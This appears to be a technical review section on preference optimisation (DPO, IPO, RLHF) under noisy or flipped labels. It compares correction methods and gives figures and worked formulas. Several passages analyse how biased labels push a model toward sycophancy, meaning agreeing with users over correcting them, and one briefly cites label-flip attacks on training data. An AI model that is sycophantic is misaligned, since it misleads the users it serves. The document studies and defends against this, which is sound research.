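The newest results come from Luo and colleagues, who reused a benchmark from *PLC-DPO* (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for two passes over 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, at β = 0.01, and had a reward model compare its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports milder losses on Plasma Plan, a planning dataset, against answers from PaLM 2-L. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tested DPO on Anthropic's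 data with GPT-4 as the judge. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) gives the accuracy with which the model ranks pairs. All four flipped labels at random:

| Source and measure | No flips added | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, win rate | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | – |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization*, win rate | – | 83.0% | 81.5% | 79.6% | – |
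| Zhang and colleagues, helpfulness win rate | 86.0% | – | 83.5% | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, harmlessness win rate | 71.0% | – | 69.5% | – | – |
| *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, accuracy | 63.6% | – | – | – | 55.2% |

The size of the drop depends partly on the opponent. Luo and colleagues compare each model with a closely related one, so small differences in quality show up clearly. But a model that beats its opponent 86% of the time can get noticeably worse and still win most comparisons.

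The shrinking of preferences at the population optimum can't explain the drop that Luo and colleagues found. At β = 0.01, the optimum still multiplies the odds of the better answer by about nine million when a 60% majority prefers it and 30% of labels are flipped. The weaker average push during a short run more likely caused the drop, perhaps along with some memorising on the second pass. Gradient weighting probably contributes little, since few pairs should reach a large margin at such a low β. If the weaker push is the main cause, most of the lost performance is improvement the model failed to make, and longer training on more labels could recover some of it.

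Training in rounds gives errors more chances to build up. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports that, at a noise ratio of 0.7, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate fell from 49.2% after the first round to 42.8% after the third. If the ratio is the share of flipped labels, most of the labels favour the worse answer, so more training should make the model worse. The result is weak evidence about datasets in which most labels are right.

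### How many real labels are wrong

Papers on noisy preferences usually put the noise rate at 20% to 40%. Gao and colleagues collected the figures behind this range, such as 19–37% for human raters on the benchmark MT-Bench, 22% for an AI judge on Reddit summaries, and 35–37% for reward models on Meta's safety and helpfulness data. Most of these figures measure how often two sources of labels disagree, not how often a label is wrong.

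Two accurate annotators can disagree often. If each prefers A 60% of the time, their labels conflict 48% of the time without either making a mistake. Even when every pair has one right answer, disagreement overstates the error rate, because an error by either annotator can cause it. Two annotators who each err independently 20% of the time disagree on 32% of pairs.

Estimates for the same dataset therefore vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, and estimated the noise at 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 39.0% in HH-RLHF. Im and Li cite 25–30% for HH-RLHF. For UltraFeedback, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) quotes human agreement of only 59–68%, which means disagreement is at least 32%. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, whose mistakes may be consistent enough for a tool like Cleanlab to miss.

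A single label isn't enough to determine whether it was flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that, if a correct and a flipped label are equally likely beforehand, even a test given the exact true preference will misclassify a label 10% of the time on a 90% pair and 40% of the time on a 60% pair. Repeated judgements from the same person give better evidence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how individual annotators scored similar prompts in two datasets.

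*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that in one of them, PRISM, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts. In the other, PluriHarms, the share was about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since similar prompts are not identical.

Noise already in a dataset also affects experiments that add more. If a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong, the "no flips" results already reflect 25% noise, and flipping a random 20% of the labels raises it to 35%. Existing noise does seem to hurt DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that dropping the pairs whose labels conflicted with an independent reward model's scores improved DPO on almost all benchmarks, for both a Llama and a Qwen model. The remaining pairs may also have been easier to learn from, so wrong labels may not explain the whole gain.

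### Reward models under the same noise

In theory, wrong labels harm a separate reward model as much as they harm DPO. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that random label flips distort the optimal reward gap and DPO's optimal margin by the same formula. The two losses also weight wrong labels in the same way.

Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be more robust than DPO in practice because its reward model underfits. Fitting a pair with only one label perfectly requires an infinite reward gap, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the gap finite and allows β to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. RLHF's protection is limited at low β, since a reward gap of 2 at β = 0.1 still allows the odds of the higher-reward response over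 the other to grow by a factor of 485 million. Underfitting may help more by keeping the reward model from memorising every wrong label. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they flipped 40% of the labels. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 78% had flipped labels, so the reward model had evidently not fitted most of the errors.

Their reward models still got much worse. The table shows how accurately a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model picked the preferred answer. The first two rows use test pairs from the same dataset, and the third uses RewardBench:

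| Training data | No flips added | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

Skywork-Reward, the most carefully curated of the three, lost the most. With 20% of labels flipped, the reward model trained on HH-RLHF lost 1.6 points of accuracy, while DPO on the same data lost 1.5 to 2.5 points of win rate. Accuracy and win rate are different measures, so the similar losses don't mean that the two methods are equally robust.

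Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the benefit of a reward model grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, until the limit on how far the policy may move from its reference becomes the constraint. The same law held when they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model instead of always marking the better answer as preferred. This noise makes the labels of close pairs unpredictable but doesn't favour any type of answer. The result therefore fits the case against amplification, but they didn't test errors that consistently favour one type of answer.

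Zhou and colleagues find a theoretical advantage for one version of RLHF, which judges each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. Its guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the answers of one good policy, whereas their guarantee for DPO requires them to cover the answers of every policy that training could produce. Without that coverage, a few wrong labels can push DPO towards answers for which the data provide little evidence. The advantage comes from allowing for uncertainty about the reward, which ordinary RLHF doesn't do, rather than from having a separate reward model.

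## Correcting DPO for wrong labels

Developers rarely know which labels are wrong, so most corrections change the loss instead of the labels. The simplest corrections need only ε, the share of labels the developer assumes to be wrong. Two of the best known are conservative DPO, which uses ε to weaken each label's effect on the model, and robust DPO, which uses it to strengthen that effect.

Ordinary DPO's loss on a pair with margin $m$ is $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$. Swapping the label changes it to $\ell(-m)$, which equals $\ell(m) + m$.

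### Weakening every label

Conservative DPO mixes in the reversed label with weight ε:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) credits this loss to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. The extra term penalises large margins, so the loss stops falling at $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. A single wrong label can therefore no longer push the margin up without limit, and at ε = 0.1 the cap is 2.20. This cap is still very loose when β is low. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2.20 multiplies the odds of the worse answer by about 3.5 billion.

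Conservative DPO limits overconfidence, but when a pair has many labels, it moves the fitted preference further from the true one. In the earlier example, 20% random flips turned a true 90% preference into a recorded 74%. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.2 shrinks this towards 50% a second time and fits a preference of 64%.

### Strengthening every label

Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

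$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why, let $m$ be the margin under the correct label. The dataset contains that label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the reversed one with probability ε, so the average loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m)$$

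The $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel, which leaves $\left((1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\right)\ell(m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)$ in the numerator. So if flips are random and $\varepsilon$ is their true rate, robust DPO has the same average loss on noisy labels as DPO has on correct ones.

A pair with only one label gets no such averaging. Its robust DPO loss is $\ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}m$, which falls towards minus infinity as the margin $m$ grows. In ordinary DPO, the gradient with respect to the margin shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, but in robust DPO its size never drops below $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, or 0.125 at ε = 0.1. Robust DPO in effect converts a recorded vote share $\tilde p$ into $\frac{\tilde p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$. At ε = 0.1, a single label changes from a 100% share to 112.5%, which no margin can match because the model's predicted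 share can't exceed 100%.

Overestimating the noise also does harm. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped, so a true 60% majority appears as 58%. A developer who sets ε to 0.3 would then estimate the majority at 70%. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by about 4,800 instead of 58. Estimates of the noise in a single dataset can differ by 30 percentage points, so an error of this size is realistic.

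Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing lower bound in their theory by assuming that the policy's scores are bounded. Under further assumptions, they prove a bound on the policy's shortfall in reward that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. Noise multiplies this bound by $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}$.

In the cleanest experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and 40% of the labels were flipped at random, which matches the method's main assumption. After 1,000 steps, the classifier's average score was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO trained on the correct labels also scored 0.99.

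Some of robust DPO's advantage may come from larger steps. When all margins are zero, its gradient is $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}$ times DPO's, which is five times as large at ε = 0.4. Comparing robust DPO with a DPO run at a higher learning rate would show how much the rest of the correction adds.

### Aiming at a finite margin

IPO, the method Azar and colleagues proposed, needs no estimate of the noise. It replaces DPO's loss with a squared one:

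$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Multiplying the bracket by β shows that each label sets a target margin of exactly ½. For a pair with one label at β = 0.1, training therefore stops raising the odds of the labelled winner once they have grown by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. If a pair has many labels and a share $\tilde p$ of them favours one answer, that answer's margin settles at $\tilde p - \frac12$. In Azar and colleagues' toy experiment, with three answers and one label per pair, the policy trained with DPO ended up always producing the top answer whatever the value of β, while the policy trained with IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

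IPO limits the damage from wrong labels but doesn't correct for them. Random flips multiply its margin by the usual factor of $1-2\eta$, where η is the true flip rate. IPO also responds weakly to correct labels. At β = 0.1, a 60% majority multiplies the odds of the preferred response by only 2.7.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, considers a dataset with 15% label noise. It recommends robust DPO if the developer knows the noise rate and IPO otherwise, because wrong labels have bounded influence on IPO. The influence is bounded in the sense that fitting a single label moves the margin only to a finite target. During training, however, the gradient of IPO's squared loss grows with the distance from that target, so a wrong label produces a larger gradient the more strongly the network prefers the better answer.

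### Estimating which labels are wrong

Flipping-aware DPO corrects the loss with the flip probability that Xu, Ye and colleagues give each pair. It puts this probability, $\varepsilon_x$, inside the logarithm:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the probability of the recorded label, allowing for the chance that it was flipped. A small logistic model estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the features described in the previous section. Training starts with a warm-up, then alternates between updating the logistic model and updating the policy.

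The gradient shows what the correction does. With $p = \sigma(m)$, it multiplies DPO's weight by

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x}$$

If the network's prediction strongly contradicts a label, $p$ is close to zero and the label loses its influence. At $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$ the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 the gradient reverses, so training treats the labelled loser as the winner.

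Votes alone can't determine $\varepsilon_x$. A recorded 60% vote could come from a true 60% preference with no flips, or from a unanimous one with 40% of the labels flipped. Telling these cases apart requires the features and the network's own predictions. Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that their estimate of the flip model converges quickly, but only when the policy already predicts the true preferences.

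Several related methods also use the policy itself to identify labels that may be wrong. *RE-PO* uses expectation-maximisation to estimate the probability that each label is correct, alternating between estimating which labels were flipped and refitting the policy. *PLC-DPO* compares each pair's margin with the recent average and keeps the label, reverses it or treats the pair as a tie. With 20% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO's flip weight was higher for a flipped pair than for an unflipped one about 73% of the time. That is much better than chance, but the method still treats many correct labels as suspect.

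### Changing the weight of each pair

Distributionally robust methods prepare for data that differ from the training sample. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, minimises

$$-\kappa\,\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell(m)/\kappa}\big]$$

where the average covers all pairs and κ is a setting separate from β. A pair's weight falls as its loss rises, so labels that contradict the policy count for less. A very large κ gives ordinary DPO.

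When a pair has many labels, this loss overstates the preference in those labels. For κ above 1, the margin settles at $\frac{\kappa}{\kappa-1}$ times their log-odds. At κ = 2 this doubles the margin, which has the same effect on the policy as halving β. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the doubling roughly offsets the shrinkage the flips cause in the log-odds, but if the labels are correct, it makes the policy overconfident.

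Other versions of DPO minimise the worst-case loss instead. *DPO-PRO* considers only uncertainty in the preferences, and criticises earlier distributionally robust variants as too conservative and too computationally demanding. Suppose, for example, that a pair has one label and the true share of votes for the preferred response could be as low as $1-\delta$. Minimising the worst-case loss then gives conservative DPO with ε = δ wherever the margin is positive.

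### Learning from a reward model's score gaps

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring back the separate reward model but not reinforcement learning. They train a reward model $r$ on the labels, score both answers in every pair once, and fit the policy's margin to the score gap:

$$\Big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) - \big[\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

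Apart from the scale of β, IPO is a special case in which the "reward model" scores every labelled winner 1 and every loser 0.

A wrong label now affects the policy only through the reward model. If that model has learned from similar pairs that the labelled loser is better, the score gap has the right sign and the policy learns the correct preference. But if the reward model has memorised the error or learned a bias from the labels, the policy learns it too. To reduce this risk, Fisch and colleagues also use ensembles of reward models, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They fit each batch to whichever reward model the policy already matches best.

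The gains were small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers introduced no bias. The ensemble version beat the supervised model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 64.2%. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) compared distillation, DPO and IPO with its own methods, which use both ratings and preference labels. The methods that used only one of the two did worse in all its experiments.

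### One wrong label under each loss

Suppose the network has learned from similar pairs to give the better answer a margin of 2. The table shows how strongly a correct or wrong new label pulls the margin towards its labelled winner. The last column shows where the margin would settle if the wrong label were the only evidence. We set ε = 0.1 and κ = 2, assume one label in ten is wrong, and scale IPO's loss so that its initial pull equals DPO's.

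| Method | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a wrong label | Final margin for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | no limit |
| Conservative DPO | 0.02 | 0.78 | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO | 0.24 | 1.01 | no limit |
| IPO | −1.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Flipping-aware DPO, $\varepsilon_x$ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.43 | no limit |
| Flipping-aware DPO, $\varepsilon_x$ = 0.6 for the wrong label | 0.10 | −0.04 | falls without limit |
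| Dr. DPO | 0.13 | 0.35 | no limit |
| Distillation, reward gap of 2 for the better answer | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Conservative DPO limits the final margin, but at the current margin of 2, a wrong label's gradient is about 41 times as large as a correct one's, compared with 7.4 times for DPO. Under IPO, even a correct label lowers the margin, because 2 is above its target. Only distillation and flipping-aware DPO can learn to favour the better answer from this pair, and both need outside evidence that the label is wrong.

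### Results on noisy preference data

Xu, Ye and colleagues compared conservative and robust DPO with their own method. They flipped the labels on pairs according to features such as length, so the errors weren't purely random. The table gives win rates against the supervised model. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which winners and losers differ more clearly.

| Model and data | Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
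|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 56.4% | 66.1% | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 0% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 77.3% | 88.7% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 20% | 30.0% | 62.3% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 36.7% | 59.0% |

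On the two larger models, neither correction with a constant ε changed the win rate by more than about one percentage point. Flipping-aware DPO gained 12 to 24 points, but the test favoured it because the flips depended on the same kinds of feature its estimator can use. With no added flips, it was no better than DPO on UltraFeedback and 1.7 points better on HH_Golden. It may therefore do little for the errors already in real data.

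*PLC-DPO* tests its own method alongside several developed by other groups. Its researchers flipped 30% of UltraFeedback's labels at random, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each method and compared its answers with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. On the 80 Vicuna questions, the win rate was 33.8% for Dr. DPO, 38.8% for RE-PO, 56.9% for ROPO, in which Liang and colleagues combine a noise-aware loss with repeated filtering, and 61.9% for *PLC-DPO*'s method. With so few questions, a five-point gap is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

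ROPO won 58.8% on these questions even when no labels were flipped, so much of its advantage over DPO may come from something other than correcting added errors. The advantage also depended on the data. On UltraFeedback without added flips, ROPO averaged 59.6% against DPO across three models and seven benchmarks, but only 46.7% once the comparison included three more datasets. Conservative DPO lost to plain DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons on the original UltraFeedback labels, which suggests that weakening every label hurts performance when most of them are right.

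### Errors that favour agreement

A constant ε can't reveal which way the errors point. In the earlier example with 12% wrong labels, the 60% vote for correcting the user fell to 57.6% with random errors and to 48% when all the errors favoured agreement. The table shows how often the optimal policy agrees with the user at β = 0.1, starting from 20%, when the developer sets ε to exactly 0.12 and κ to 2:

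| Method | Random errors | All errors towards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.2% | 36% |
| Conservative DPO | 2.4% | 31% |
| Robust DPO | 0.4% | 42% |
| IPO | 10% | 23% |
| Dr. DPO | 0.05% | 55% |

Robust DPO recovers the 0.4% rate of agreement that DPO would reach on correct labels when the label errors are random. If the errors favour agreement, robust DPO does worse than no correction, even though the developer knows the exact error rate. This is because it strengthens the majority preference in the labels, which in this case is wrong. IPO's 23% rate reflects its weak response to all labels, since even correct labels would only lower it to 8%.

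Deliberate tampering can cause the same problem. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that earlier robust versions of DPO mainly address random noise or shifts in the data. A correction for random errors can fail when someone chooses which labels to change, and knowing how many labels are wrong isn't enough to fix the correction.

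Methods that look for suspicious labels may reinforce a shared bias. Once a policy has learned to favour agreement, a label that favours correcting the user contradicts it and looks like a mistake. *PLC-DPO* might then reverse the correct label. *PLC-DPO* acknowledges that the margin can mislead when the policy and the reference share systematic errors. Flipping-aware DPO can't correct a shared bias either, because its noise model can't represent annotators who favour one kind of answer.

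*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad et al., 2025) models the direction of the bias explicitly. Its method, CNRPO, needs an extra dataset for each suspected bias. It first trains the model to show the bias whenever a special marker appears in the prompt. During the main training, CNRPO uses the marked prompt to estimate how strongly the bias alone favours the labelled winner, and adds this estimate inside the sigmoid. If the bias already explains the label, the policy learns less from it. The agreement penalty discussed earlier adds an offset in the same place, but gets it from a detector.

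Afzali and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback with artificial labels that favoured long answers. At a noise level of 30%, robust DPO won 57% of comparisons with the supervised model, against 36% for DPO, 45% for IPO and 49% for CNRPO. But robust DPO wrote the longest answers, averaging 450 tokens compared with 407 for DPO and 363 for CNRPO. GPT-4 judged the comparisons and may itself favour long answers, and the test used only 150 prompts. In a separate test with labels that favoured harmful answers, CNRPO had the lowest harmfulness score at all three noise levels. At the highest level, 15%, robust DPO scored worse than DPO.

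Fisch and colleagues' ensemble also requires the developer to know which bias to look for. They relabelled pairs of Reddit summaries with a reward model whose judgements they treated as the truth, then selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained the ensemble's five reward models on subsets with different shares of long winners. When longer summaries won no more than half of the time, the ensemble was generally the best method, and all the distilled versions beat DPO and IPO. Every label in this experiment was correct, so the result concerns a misleading selection of pairs. For sycophancy, a developer could build the subsets around how often the winning response agrees with the user, but the ensemble would still need a reward model without the bias.

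### Labelling the same pair again

Repeated labelling reduces random errors without changing DPO. If every pair has one right answer and each annotator independently errs 20% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. Labelling each pair then costs three or five times as much.

The same money might be better spent on labelling new pairs. A label with error rate $\eta$ is worth roughly $(1-2\eta)^2$ of a correct one, so 30,000 pairs with 20% errors are worth about 10,800 correct labels. Buying three labels for each of 10,000 pairs and keeping only the majority is worth about 6,300. This comparison assumes that the network can combine evidence from similar pairs. A second label is more valuable for unusual prompts with no close neighbours in the dataset.

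Keeping every vote is better than keeping only the majority label, because a split vote gives DPO a finite margin to aim for and repeated labels show how much annotators disagree. But a developer who uses that disagreement to set ε can mistake differences in preference for labelling errors. If accurate annotators split 60% to 40%, two of them chosen at random will disagree 48% of the time. A developer who assumes that every pair has a right answer would attribute this to a 40% error rate, and robust DPO with ε = 0.4 would then turn the 60% preference into 100%.

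*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests relabelling only the most uncertain pairs, which costs less than relabelling them all. It also suggests dropping pairs on which fewer than 70% of annotators agree, but that would remove every pair with a 60% majority, including those that reflect a real difference of opinion.

Repeated labelling doesn't remove a bias that raters share, and keeping only the majority label strengthens it. If 52% of a large pool of raters would choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them, a single rater would choose the correction 48% of the time, but a majority of 1,001 raters would do so only about 10% of the time. To expose the error, at least some of the new labels have to come from people who don't share the bias, or from a check of the facts.
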